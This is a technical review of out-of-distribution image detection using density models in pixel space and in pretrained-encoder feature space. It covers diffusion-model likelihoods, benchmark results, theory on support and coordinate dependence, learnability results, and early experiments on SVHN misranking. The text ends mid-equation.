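# Detecting out-of-distribution images with density models in pixel space and in representation space

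## The detection task, the two spaces and the benchmarks

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from the same distribution as a system's training data. One long-standing approach for images fits a probability density to the training images and rejects any new image where that density is low. The density model can work in pixel space, where a 32×32 colour image is a point with 3,072 coordinates, one for each colour value. It can also work in representation space, where the image is a feature vector, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers that a fixed, pretrained neural network (the encoder) computes from the pixels. The two choices give very different results on some standard tests, and the cause is not settled.

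### The task and its threshold

The designer of such a detector has only in-distribution (ID) data, without class labels or examples of what the detector should reject. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas et al., 2025) describes the procedure. The designer fits a density model $p_\theta$ to the ID data, computes the log-likelihood $\log p_\theta$ of each test image, and accepts the image as ID if the log-likelihood is at least a threshold $\lambda$.

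The threshold also comes from ID data. Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, sets it on ID images held out of training. To accept 95% of ID inputs, a designer with 1,000 such images sets $\lambda$ just above the 50th-lowest log-likelihood. The log-likelihood here is the detection score, the number a detector uses to rank images from ID to OOD. Other detection scores include distances to training examples and errors in reconstructing the image.

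Neural networks are often overconfident on inputs unlike their training data (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*), so a deployed system can return a wrong answer with no sign that the answer is unreliable. Detecting such inputs lets the system withhold its answer or pass the case to a person, which matters most in fields such as healthcare and robotics.

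The label-free setting is practical where expert annotation is expensive, as it is for microscope images of tissue. Ding and colleagues test it on such images, treating those without tumours as ID and using the detector to flag those with tumours.

### AUROC and FPR95

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random ID image ranks as more in-distribution than a random OOD image. For example, if three ID images have log-likelihoods −1, −2 and −4, and three OOD images have −3, −5 and −6, there are nine pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The ID images at −1 and −2 score higher than all three OOD images, and the ID image at −4 scores higher than the two at −5 and −6. Eight of the nine pairs are therefore ranked correctly, and the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.889.

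A random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means that the ranking is mostly reversed. AUROC depends only on the order of the log-likelihoods, so multiplying them all by ten does not change it. A benchmark is saturated when several detectors score so close to 1.0 that it no longer separates them.

FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. In the toy example, −4 is the strictest threshold that accepts all three ID images. It also accepts the OOD image at −3, so the false positive rate is one in three.

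The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same detector. On blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Bhuyan reports a respectable-looking AUROC of 0.907 for one model but an FPR95 of 0.551, which means the model accepts more than half of the corrupted images at the FPR95 threshold.

### How a diffusion model yields a log-likelihood

Diffusion models are best known as image generators, but they also yield a density. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues describe the method in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020).

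The calculation starts from a noising process with no trainable parts:

$$d\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x},t)\,dt + g(t)\,d\mathbf{w}$$

Here $\mathbf{f}$ is the drift, $\mathbf{w}$ is Brownian motion and $g$ sets the strength of the noise. In the common variance-preserving form, $\mathbf{f}=-\tfrac12\beta(t)\mathbf{x}$ and $g=\sqrt{\beta(t)}$, with $\beta$ rising from 0.1 to 20 as $t$ runs from 0 to 1. By $t=1$, the process has multiplied the original values by about 0.007 and replaced them almost entirely with Gaussian noise.

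A neural network then learns the score function $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \log p_t(\mathbf{x})$, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data at time $t$. This gradient has no known formula for real photographs, but the corresponding gradient for one training image with a known amount of Gaussian noise has a closed form. It points from the noisy image towards the shrunken clean one. Training minimises the squared difference between the network's output $\mathbf{s}_\theta(\mathbf{x},t)$ and this target, averaged over images, noise draws and times. With enough data and capacity, the best solution equals the true score function.

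The learned score function turns the random process into a deterministic one, the probability flow ODE (ordinary differential equation):

$$\frac{d\mathbf{x}}{dt} = \tilde{\mathbf{f}}_\theta(\mathbf{x},t) = \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x},t) - \tfrac12 g(t)^2\,\mathbf{s}_\theta(\mathbf{x},t)$$

If the score function is exact, this equation and the noising process share the same density at every moment. Under the ODE, though, each image follows a single path to a single endpoint $\mathbf{x}(T)$. The density at the endpoint is easy to evaluate, because it is a plain Gaussian. To get back to the density of the original image, the calculation must track how much the flow stretched or squeezed the space around the path. The change-of-variables formula does this:

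$$\log p_0(\mathbf{x}(0)) = \int_0^T D(t)\,dt + \log p_T(\mathbf{x}(T))$$

Here $D(t)$ is the divergence $\nabla\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{f}}_\theta$ at the point that the path has reached at time $t$. It is negative where the flow squeezes. If the flow halves small distances along one coordinate, the integral contributes $\log\tfrac12$, about −0.69, because the same probability filled twice the length at the start. (Bhuyan prints the formula with a minus sign before the integral, which would fit a flow running the other way.)

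The divergence takes the most computation. It is the sum of the diagonal entries of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of $\tilde{\mathbf{f}}_\theta$, and computing each entry separately would take thousands of passes through the network at every step. Hutchinson's trace estimate avoids this by drawing a random vector $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ with mean zero and identity covariance and computing $\boldsymbol\epsilon^{\mathsf T}(\nabla\tilde{\mathbf{f}}_\theta)\,\boldsymbol\epsilon$. The expected value of this product is exactly the divergence, and each draw takes about as much computation as one evaluation of the network. Bhuyan averages ten draws.

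Papers often call the result the exact log-likelihood. It is exact, up to numerical error, for the density that the ODE defines, which may differ from the density of the data. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) treats the ODE and the random reverse process as two separate probabilistic models built on one learned score function. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) states that if the learned score function is imperfect, the score-matching loss gives no theoretical bound on the distance between the ODE's density and the data's. This is relevant to OOD detection because the detector evaluates the network on inputs unlike its training data.

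Other authors use the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which takes less computation than a model's log-likelihood and never exceeds it. For a CIFAR-10 model, Song and colleagues report 3.75 bits per colour value using the bound and 3.28 using the ODE, where lower is better. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the bound applied to whole-number pixel values and the ODE figure to pixel values with a little uniform noise added. The figures that Heng and colleagues label "NLL", for negative log-likelihood, are negative ELBOs.

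This computation works the same way on 3,072 pixel values as on a feature vector of 512 to 2,048 numbers. Ding and colleagues use the same integral with the feature vector $\mathbf{z}$ in place of $\mathbf{x}$. Pixel-space models learn the score function with large convolutional networks, whereas a plain multilayer network is enough for features and takes less compute. Bhuyan's model for 512 features has 7.5 million parameters. Ding and colleagues train their model in about 12 minutes on one consumer graphics card and then compute 1,500 log-likelihoods a second.

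### The encoders

An encoder's features depend on its training images and on the task that it learned from them.

ResNet is a family of convolutional networks, usually trained to classify images. The feature vector consists of the activations of the layer just before the class outputs, with 512 numbers for ResNet-18 and 2,048 for ResNet-50. Some experiments use a ResNet trained on CIFAR. For example, *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) uses the ResNet-18 networks that the OpenOOD benchmark suite supplies for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Other experiments use a ResNet trained on ImageNet, a far larger and more varied collection of photographs. Training an encoder to separate ten kinds of object does little to make it represent anything else, even if it has the same architecture as one trained on ImageNet.

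The remaining encoders here are vision transformers, networks that cut an image into square patches and process the patches together:

- CLIP learned from about 400 million images and captions from the web, by matching each image to its own caption. The version that Bhuyan uses gives 512 features.
- DINO learned from ImageNet-1K without labels. One network learns to reproduce the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on different crops of the same picture. It gives 768 features.
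- DINOv2 extends that method to a curated set of 142 million images, also with 768 features in the version used here.
- MAE, the masked autoencoder, also learned from ImageNet-1K without labels. It hides most of an image's patches and reconstructs their pixels. It gives 768 features.

Using a pretrained encoder relaxes the assumption that the designer has only ID data. The density model is still fitted only to CIFAR-10 features, but CLIP's training images include many kinds of people and surfaces. A detector built on CLIP therefore uses information about faces and textures that is unavailable to a pixel-space model fitted to CIFAR-10.

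### The datasets and the kinds of shift

Seven datasets recur in this literature.

| Dataset | Content | Size | Native resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle | 50,000 training, 10,000 test | 32×32 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs in 100 finer classes | 50,000 training, 10,000 test | 32×32 |
| SVHN | Digits cropped from street-level photographs of house numbers | 73,257 training, 26,032 test | 32×32 |
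| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | 202,599 | 178×218 in the aligned version |
| DTD, also called Textures | Close views of surfaces in 47 categories, such as striped or cracked | 5,640 | 300×300 to 640×640 |
| CIFAR-10C | CIFAR-10 test images under 15 corruptions, each at five strengths | 10,000 per corruption and strength | 32×32 |
| ImageNet-1K | Photographs in 1,000 categories | About 1.28 million training, 50,000 validation | Varies, typically several hundred pixels a side |

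Few experiments use every dataset at its native size. Experiments with a pixel-space detector for CIFAR-10 typically shrink face and texture images to 32×32. Bhuyan's encoders take 224×224 inputs, so CIFAR images have to be enlarged sevenfold on each side before encoding, and large texture photographs have to be shrunk.

Far-OOD images differ greatly from the ID images, as faces or textures do from the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. Near-OOD images closely resemble the ID images, and the standard case is CIFAR-100 as OOD data with CIFAR-10 as ID data. CIFAR-100, for instance, has a class for pickup trucks, which CIFAR-10's truck class leaves out. With ImageNet-1K as ID data, Ding and colleagues count Textures as far-OOD and ImageNet-O, a collection of images from outside ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes, as near-OOD.

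Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the imaging conditions change. CIFAR-10C, for example, contains CIFAR-10 images of cats, ships and other classes with blur, noise or fog added. Whether a detector should flag a blurred cat depends on the application. A classifier may still label the image correctly, and a system that rejected every slightly blurred photograph would be a nuisance.

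Authors draw these lines in different places. Bhuyan's results table lists SVHN and CIFAR-10C with CIFAR-100 under near-OOD. But house numbers look very different from animals or vehicles, and OpenOOD counts SVHN as far-OOD. An average over "near-OOD" benchmarks can therefore mean different things in different papers.

### CIFAR-10 against CelebA

*EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether diffusion likelihood in pixel space could distinguish CelebA faces from CIFAR-10 images. Faces should be easy to detect for a model fitted to CIFAR-10, which has no class for people. On 500 images from each dataset, all at 32×32, the AUROC was 0.599, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. The standard error with samples of that size is about 0.02, so sampling error cannot explain so low a figure. Heng and colleagues, using the ELBO, found 0.574 for the same pair of datasets.

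Bhuyan fitted a diffusion model to the 512 CLIP features of the CIFAR-10 training images and computed log-likelihoods with the probability flow ODE. The AUROC against CelebA was 1.000. Bhuyan attributes the gap to face images having "no support" in representation space, i.e. their features fall outside the region that holds the ID features. But the detectors that scored 0.599 and 1.000 differ in more than the space they use. Shoushtari and colleagues computed their likelihoods with OpenAI's improved-diffusion code and do not describe the calculation as the probability flow integral. They also used a different image resolution, and only Bhuyan's detector had an encoder trained on hundreds of millions of other images.

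## What theory says about density, support and encoders

Bhuyan explains the gap by saying that "face and texture images have no support" in representation space. The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set that holds all of its probability. Bhuyan does not prove that the features of faces and textures lie outside the support of the CIFAR-10 features, and does not measure either region. When CIFAR-100 replaces CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the AUROC of a DINOv2 model on CelebA falls to 0.947. Bhuyan suggests that this is because 100 classes slightly reduce the "support gap".

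Taken literally, this support argument cannot explain why detection works in representation space but fails in pixel space. If faces lie outside the support of CIFAR-10 in representation space, they also lie outside it in pixel space.

### What an encoder cannot add

Let $P$ be the distribution of ID images, $Q$ the distribution of OOD images and $\phi$ the encoder. Passing images from $P$ through the encoder gives features with their own distribution $P_\phi$, defined for any region $B$ of representation space by

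$$P_\phi(B) = P\big(\{\mathbf{x} : \phi(\mathbf{x}) \in B\}\big)$$

The probability that a CIFAR-10 feature vector lands in $B$ is the probability of drawing an image that the encoder maps into $B$. The distribution of the OOD features, $Q_\phi$, is defined in the same way.

If $P_\phi$ and $Q_\phi$ have disjoint supports, a detector that accepts an image exactly when its features lie in the support of $P_\phi$ is perfect. Thresholding the exact ID density also works. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) point out in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that this density is positive for ID samples and zero for OOD samples, so every ID sample ranks higher and the AUROC is 1. Disjoint supports would thus be enough to produce saturation, given an exact density. Zhang et al. also prove that if OOD samples sometimes fall where the ID density is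 positive, every test has a non-zero probability of error.

The difficulty appears when the same reasoning is applied to pixels. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any one set:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when some set separates them perfectly. For a deterministic encoder,

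$$\mathrm{TV}(P_\phi,Q_\phi) = \sup_B \big|P(\phi^{-1}(B)) - Q(\phi^{-1}(B))\big| \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

where $\phi^{-1}(B)$ is the set of images that the encoder maps into $B$. The inequality holds because each $\phi^{-1}(B)$ is one of the sets of images $A$ over which the pixel-space distance takes its maximum. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, the general rule that processing data cannot make two sources easier to tell apart. There is also a direct way to see it. A detector that works on features is already a detector that works on pixels, with the encoder as its first step. The best possible pixel-space detector is therefore at least as good as the best possible detector on features.

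In Bhuyan's own results, the CLIP detector accepts no CelebA images, to three decimal places, at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images. Apart from sampling error, the total variation distance between the two sets of features is therefore at least about 0.95, and the distance between the images given to the encoder must be at least as large.

If the ID and OOD features have disjoint supports, then the ID and OOD images do too. The set of images that the encoder maps into the ID feature support has probability 1 under $P$, and the set that it maps into the OOD feature support has probability 1 under $Q$. These two sets are disjoint, and they are closed because the encoder is continuous, so they contain the supports of $P$ and $Q$ respectively. The converse fails because an encoder that maps every image to the same vector gives any two image distributions the same feature distribution.

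Zhang and colleagues reach the same conclusion about pixel space with a simpler argument. They observe that nobody would expect to draw an SVHN house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many samples. A celebrity portrait is about as unlikely, since CIFAR-10's ten classes are all animals and vehicles. So faces also lie outside the support of CIFAR-10 in pixel space, yet the pixel-space likelihood of Shoushtari and colleagues had an AUROC of only 0.599 on them. Because the supports are disjoint in both pixel space and representation space, disjoint support cannot explain why detection performance differs between the two.

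Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, doubt that the pixel supports are disjoint. They note that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either dataset makes its density non-zero everywhere in pixel space. Their objection also shows that support has little to do with detection, although the supports overlap if they are right, which might seem to rescue the support argument. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 grey levels per colour value moves a 3,072-value image by about 0.55 grey levels in Euclidean distance. The change would be invisible and would barely affect a good detector, but it would make two disjoint supports both cover the whole space.

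The fitted density is also positive everywhere, even without added noise. A diffusion model's log-likelihood is the log-density of a Gaussian at the endpoint of the flow plus an integral along the path, and both terms are finite for any input. The support of Bhuyan's fitted model is therefore all of representation space, so every face has positive density under it. Faces could have zero density only under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 features, which the detector never evaluates.

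### A version of the argument that can be true

A workable version has two requirements, neither of which refers to support. The encoder must keep the ID and OOD images apart, so that the total variation distance between $P_\phi$ and $Q_\phi$ is close to 1. The fitted density must also be lower at the OOD features than at almost all of the ID features.

Suppose that for some threshold $\lambda$, a share $1-\varepsilon$ of ID images have a log-likelihood of at least $\lambda$ and a share $1-\delta$ of OOD images fall below it. Then a random ID image has a higher log-likelihood than a random OOD image with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\delta)$. This probability is the AUROC, so if both shares are 99.9%, the AUROC is at least 0.998. Neither distribution needs bounded support, and the fitted model need not be accurate in any other respect.

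If a density threshold separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution images, the encoder must have kept the two groups apart, because the set of representations above the threshold has a different probability under each group. The requirements on the encoder and the density are still worth stating separately, because they fail for different reasons. If the encoder merges the groups, no density model can recover the difference. If it keeps them apart and detection still fails, the problem is how the density ranks them.

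In-distribution and out-of-distribution images are separable in pixel space, so density models must fail there by ranking them wrongly. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to estimation error, with the models assigning high density where the true density is zero. Others have proposed image complexity or intrinsic dimension as explanations. Estimation error is a plausible cause, but an exact density can also be higher for out-of-distribution images than for in-distribution ones.

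### A Gaussian example

Take 3,072 dimensions, as in a 32×32 colour image. Let the ID distribution be $N(0,I)$, in which every coordinate is an independent standard normal, and let the OOD distribution be $N(0,\,0.64\,I)$, in which every coordinate has standard deviation 0.8. The OOD samples resemble ID samples with the contrast turned down. Suppose that the detector has the exact ID density, with no estimation error:

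$$\log p(\mathbf{x}) = -\tfrac{3072}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac12\|\mathbf{x}\|^2$$

The log-likelihood depends only on the squared length $\|\mathbf{x}\|^2$, which averages 3,072 for ID samples and $0.64 \times 3072 \approx 1966$ for OOD samples. The log-likelihood of OOD samples is higher by half this difference on average, or about 553 nats. The standard deviation is only about 39 nats for ID samples and 25 for OOD samples, so almost every OOD sample has a higher log-likelihood than almost every ID sample, and the AUROC is practically 0.

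The density of $N(0,I)$ is highest at the origin, but in high dimensions there is very little volume near the origin. Most samples therefore lie near a sphere of radius $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$, a result Le Lan and Dinh cite as the Gaussian annulus theorem. The OOD samples lie near a sphere of radius 44.3, where the ID density is higher but ID samples almost never occur.

Suppose we replace the 3,072 coordinates with one feature, $t = \|\mathbf{x}\|^2/3072$. For ID samples, $t$ has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2/3072} \approx 0.0255$. For OOD samples, its mean is 0.64, about 14 ID standard deviations lower. The exact ID density of $t$ peaks very close to 1, and the log-density at 0.64 is about 132 nats below the peak. A detector that thresholds this density has an AUROC of practically 1.

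The supports overlap completely in both spaces, since both distributions cover all of the 3,072-dimensional space and allow any positive value of $t$. The encoder adds no information, as the data-processing inequality requires. The original log-likelihood is a constant minus $1536\,t$, so both detectors depend on the image only through $t$. The pixel detector classifies a small $t$ as normal, while the feature detector classifies a $t$ far from 1 in either direction as abnormal.

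Rejecting inputs with unusually high log-likelihoods, as well as those with unusually low ones, could repair the pixel-space detector without an encoder. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes such a test, which checks whether an input belongs to the model's typical set. Nearly all of the model's samples fall in this set, but it may not include the points of highest density.

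Zhang and colleagues object to applying this explanation to real images because it requires OOD images to lie inside the support of the ID distribution, and they think images of house numbers do not. Le Lan and Dinh think the supports may well overlap. A finite set of images cannot show whether they do, since adding a negligible amount of noise can change the answer. The example still shows that misranking can occur without estimation error, and that changing the representation can correct it even if the supports still overlap.

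### When the encoder discards the difference

An encoder can also make detection worse by discarding the information that separates ID from OOD images. Suppose that the last of the 3,072 coordinates always lies between 0 and 1 for ID images and between 2 and 3 for OOD images. The other 3,071 coordinates have the same distribution in both groups and are independent of the last. In pixel space the supports are disjoint, so the exact ID density gives an AUROC of 1. If an encoder drops the last coordinate, the ID and OOD features have the same distribution. The total variation distance falls from 1 to 0, and every detector on these features has an AUROC of 0.5.

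Something close to this happens when a classifier learns from one narrow kind of image. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, divide an image's content into class features, which indicate its label, and domain features, which indicate what kind of image it is, such as an X-ray. When all the training images are X-rays, knowing that an image is an X-ray does not help to predict the disease. Their theorem concerns an idealised form of training that minimises

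$$\mathcal{L} = I(\mathbf{x};\mathbf{z}) - \beta\, I(\mathbf{z};y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information (how much one variable reveals about another), $y$ is the label and $\beta$ sets the trade-off between compression and prediction. The first term penalises all the information that the features $\mathbf{z}$ retain about the image, and the second rewards only the information that helps to predict the label. Domain features therefore increase the penalty without increasing the reward. Yang and colleagues prove that the best $\mathbf{z}$ that retains all the information about the label contains no information about the domain features.

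Real training does not minimise this quantity exactly, and Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur, but their experiments are consistent with the theory. Detectors built on models trained on medical images had an FPR95 of 53% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Across their single-domain datasets, a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the ID classes had an FPR95 of 38.9% on images from other domains. Nearest-neighbour distances on frozen pretrained features reduced this to 0.9%. On unfamiliar classes within the same domain, however, the frozen features did worse than the fine-tuned network, with an FPR95 of 79.7% against 61.8%.

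Broad pretraining evidently preserves differences between kinds of image that narrow supervised training may discard, but it does not guarantee finer distinctions. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on ID classes cannot be expected to identify OOD inputs, because its training did not require it to represent them differently from ID inputs.

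### Density depends on the coordinates

Even an encoder that discards nothing can change a density ranking completely. If $f$ is an invertible, differentiable map and $\mathbf{z} = f(\mathbf{x})$, the densities in the two spaces are related by the change-of-variables formula:

$$p_Z(f(\mathbf{x})) = p_X(\mathbf{x})\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial \mathbf{x}}\right|^{-1}$$

The determinant measures how much $f$ expands volume near $\mathbf{x}$. Stretching a region lowers its density, and squeezing it raises the density.

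An invertible map can reverse which points have the higher density. For example, let $x$ lie between 0 and 2, with density 0.9 on the first half of the interval and 0.1 on the second. Stretching the first half to nine times its length and squeezing the second half to a ninth of its length changes their densities to 0.1 and 0.9, respectively.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that such a map exists for almost any ranking one might want. Take a strictly positive density $p_X$ on a convex region and any continuous function $s(\mathbf{x})$ that stays above some positive number. There is then a continuous, invertible map under which the new density at the image of each $\mathbf{x}$ is exactly $s(\mathbf{x})$. Their construction leaves every coordinate alone except the last, which it replaces with

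$$z_D = \int_0^{x_D} \frac{p_X(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},u)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},u)}\,du$$

The expansion factor of this map is $p_X/s$, and dividing $p_X$ by it gives $s$. Choosing an $s$ that is small on the ID images and large on the OOD images could ruin a good detector, and the opposite choice would rescue a bad one. Neither choice would change the total variation distance, because an invertible map loses no information.

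Fixing the distribution of the features in advance, for instance as a standard Gaussian, does not determine which inputs get high density. For any chosen inlier and outlier in two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a map that swaps their densities and leaves the distribution unchanged.

They also give an example in ordinary colour coordinates. They generate 15,625 pixels. Nearly all are close to black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. (The paper prints the share of white pixels as $1001^{-3}$, but its reported densities fit $1/1001$.) The white pixels look like the anomalies, but they have the same density as the black pixels because the black ones are spread over a volume a thousand times larger. A density threshold picks out only the dark grey pixels, which are almost indistinguishable from black.

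These are existence proofs, and real encoders are neither invertible nor designed to make a detector fail. But the proofs do show that whether low density marks an anomaly depends on the coordinates. A detector that thresholds the density of CLIP features therefore assumes that CLIP's training has placed unusual images in sparse regions.

Unlike a single density, the ratio of two densities, $p(\mathbf{x})/q(\mathbf{x})$, stays the same under an invertible map, because the map divides both densities by the same expansion factor. However, using this ratio to detect OOD images requires an explicit guess at the OOD density $q$.

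### When low density is the best test

Järve and colleagues identify one such guess under which the ID density alone is the best possible detection score. They assume that OOD data are spread uniformly over the region where ID data can occur. Their proof starts from the likelihood ratio

$$r(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{p_O(\mathbf{x})}{p_I(\mathbf{x})}$$

where $p_O$ and $p_I$ are the OOD and ID densities. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, rejecting inputs with a large $r$ catches the largest possible share of OOD inputs for any given share of ID inputs wrongly rejected. A detector that is best at every such trade-off also has the highest AUROC. Since AUROC depends only on order, any detection score that ranks inputs in the same order as $r$ does equally well.

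For the ID density to give that order, $r$ must be a decreasing function of $p_I$, so $p_O$ must be equal at any two points where $p_I$ is equal. A constant $p_O = c$ meets this requirement. It gives $r = c/p_I$, so the lower the ID density, the higher the likelihood ratio. Järve and colleagues credit Christopher Bishop with the result that a density threshold is the right decision rule under uniform OOD data. They add that this rule also maximises AUROC.

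The Gaussian example shows how much the best rule depends on the guess. The OOD density is proportional to $p_I^{1/0.64}$, so inputs with equal $p_I$ also have equal OOD density. But the likelihood ratio is proportional to $p_I^{0.5625}$, which increases with $p_I$. The best rule is therefore to reject inputs with *high* density, and the worst is to reject those with low density. If the OOD samples were more spread out than the ID samples, with a variance above 1, rejecting low density would be optimal.

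Zhang and colleagues conclude from the same lemma that, when the supports overlap, a wrong model of the ID data can detect OOD images better than the true one. If the ratio $p_I/p_O$ can be normalised into a density, a model equal to the normalised ratio detects as well as any detector can, even though it describes the ID data poorly. Improving a density model's fit therefore need not improve its AUROC.

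Järve and colleagues hypothesise that some transformation of the space can always make the OOD data uniform, and leave this to future work. For a single known OOD distribution with a strictly positive density on a convex region, Le Lan and Dinh describe a standard construction that does this. The map expands volume near $\mathbf{x}$ by a factor of $p_O(\mathbf{x})$, so the ID density in the new coordinates is $p_I(\mathbf{x})/p_O(\mathbf{x})$. Thresholding that density is therefore the likelihood-ratio test, and building the map requires the OOD distribution, which the designer lacks. A map that made faces uniform would also generally leave textures and house numbers non-uniform.

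There is no evidence that CLIP or any other encoder spreads OOD images uniformly. Faces are a narrow category, so their features should cluster. The theorem therefore does not explain the saturation on CelebA. An AUROC of 1 requires only that the cluster lie where the fitted ID density is low.

### What ID data alone can teach

The results so far mostly assume that the densities are known. A real detector learns from a finite sample of ID images and must handle OOD data that its designer did not choose. Zhang and colleagues prove that no detection score can beat chance on every OOD distribution. A score reduces each image to one number, and an OOD distribution can differ from the ID distribution while producing the same distribution of that number. In the Gaussian example, the OOD images could all be multiples of a single picture, with lengths distributed like those of ID samples. Their log-likelihoods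 and values of $t$ would then have the same distributions as those of ID images, and both detectors would have an AUROC of 0.5.

Any guarantee must therefore restrict the OOD distributions it covers. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask which restrictions are enough. They call detection learnable for a family of ID–OOD pairs if some algorithm, given only ID samples, approaches the lowest error its class of models can achieve. The same rate of convergence must hold for every pair.

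The first obstacle is overlap between the ID and OOD distributions. If the two are identical and a share $\alpha$ of test inputs is OOD, the lowest achievable error is the smaller of $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, reached by accepting every input when OOD inputs are rare and rejecting every input when they are common. But the ID training sample carries no information about $\alpha$, so the algorithm must choose one rule for all values, and no single rule is best for both small and large $\alpha$. Fang and colleagues prove that partial overlap causes the same failure if the class of models includes rules that make no errors on the ID data alone and rules that make none on the OOD data alone. Some near-OOD tasks probably have this problem. For example, CIFAR-100's pickup trucks may overlap with CIFAR-10's trucks, and by the data-processing inequality no encoder can remove an overlap that is present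 in the images.

Removing the overlap between supports is not enough to make detection learnable. Fang and colleagues prove that, over the family of all pairs with disjoint supports, detection by fully connected networks is learnable only if the input space is finite. Eight-bit images of 32×32 pixels do form a finite set, but it has about $10^{7398}$ members, so the exception does not help in practice. Their follow-up, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), obtains similar results for AUROC. If the space is finite, the supports are disjoint and the class of ranking functions meets a mild condition, detection is learnable exactly when the class contains a perfect ranking for every pair in the family.

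*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the negative result. Disjoint supports do not make detection learnable, even if the detector can be any function and the required number of samples can vary between pairs of ID and OOD distributions. Any finite ID sample leaves gaps between its points. A detector cannot determine from the sample whether those gaps contain ID or OOD data, because this varies between pairs.

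Garov and Chaudhuri prove that OOD detection is learnable when a minimum distance separates the ID and OOD supports. Fang and colleagues call this case far-OOD detection and define it as supports more than some distance $\tau$ apart. A detector can then reject any input that is farther than $\tau$ from every training example. This rule never accepts an OOD input, because every OOD input is farther than $\tau$ from the whole ID support. It also accepts nearly every ID input once the training sample is dense enough for nearly all of them to have a training example within $\tau$. If the ID supports also have bounded diameter, Garov and Chaudhuri show that a single sample size suffices for all ID-OOD pairs. They observe that a suitably trained network may produce such separation in its representation space.

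An encoder can help without violating the data-processing inequality, because it can move disjoint supports further apart even though it cannot make overlapping supports disjoint. If it draws CIFAR-10 images together while keeping faces far from them, 50,000 training images may cover the ID region well enough to separate the two, even if they cover it far too thinly in pixel space. Bhuyan does not report the distance between the supports, but nearest-neighbour distances on the same CLIP features separate CelebA from CIFAR-10 as completely as the diffusion model does, which is what we would expect if the supports were far apart.

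## Experiments on why pixel-space likelihood misranks images

Most experiments on this question date from 2018 to 2021, before diffusion models became common detectors. Researchers mainly used normalizing flows and autoregressive models. Normalizing flows turn an image into Gaussian noise through invertible layers, which gives an exact log-likelihood. Autoregressive models predict each pixel from the pixels before it. Researchers used SVHN house numbers as out-of-distribution images far more often than faces. Models trained on CIFAR-10 make different mistakes on the two. They give house numbers higher likelihoods than they give CIFAR-10 images, but the likelihoods they give faces overlap with those of CIFAR-10 images.

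### Higher likelihood for house numbers

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) fitted a flow called Glow to CIFAR-10 and measured log-likelihood in bits per colour value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits and SVHN images only 2.389. Over 3,072 colour values, this gave the average SVHN image a log-likelihood about 3,300 bits higher. An autoregressive model (PixelCNN) and a variational autoencoder also gave SVHN images higher likelihoods. Averaging five separately trained Glow models did not correct the ranking, and neither would stopping early, because SVHN ranked higher throughout training. A Glow fitted to SVHN, however, did not rank CIFAR-10 higher.

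A flow's log-likelihood is the log-density of the final noise vector plus a term for how much the flow stretches volume around the image. Nalisnick and colleagues tested whether the volume term caused the misranking, since it was much higher for SVHN. They rebuilt Glow so that the term was the same for every image, and SVHN still ranked higher.

They then approximated the model's log-density by a quadratic around the mean image, assuming that both datasets have the same mean. With $p$ for the ID distribution, $q$ for the OOD distribution and $p_\theta$ for the model, the difference in average log-likelihood is

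$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_p[\log p_\theta]\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\{\nabla^2\log p_\theta(\mathbf{x}_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_p)\}$$

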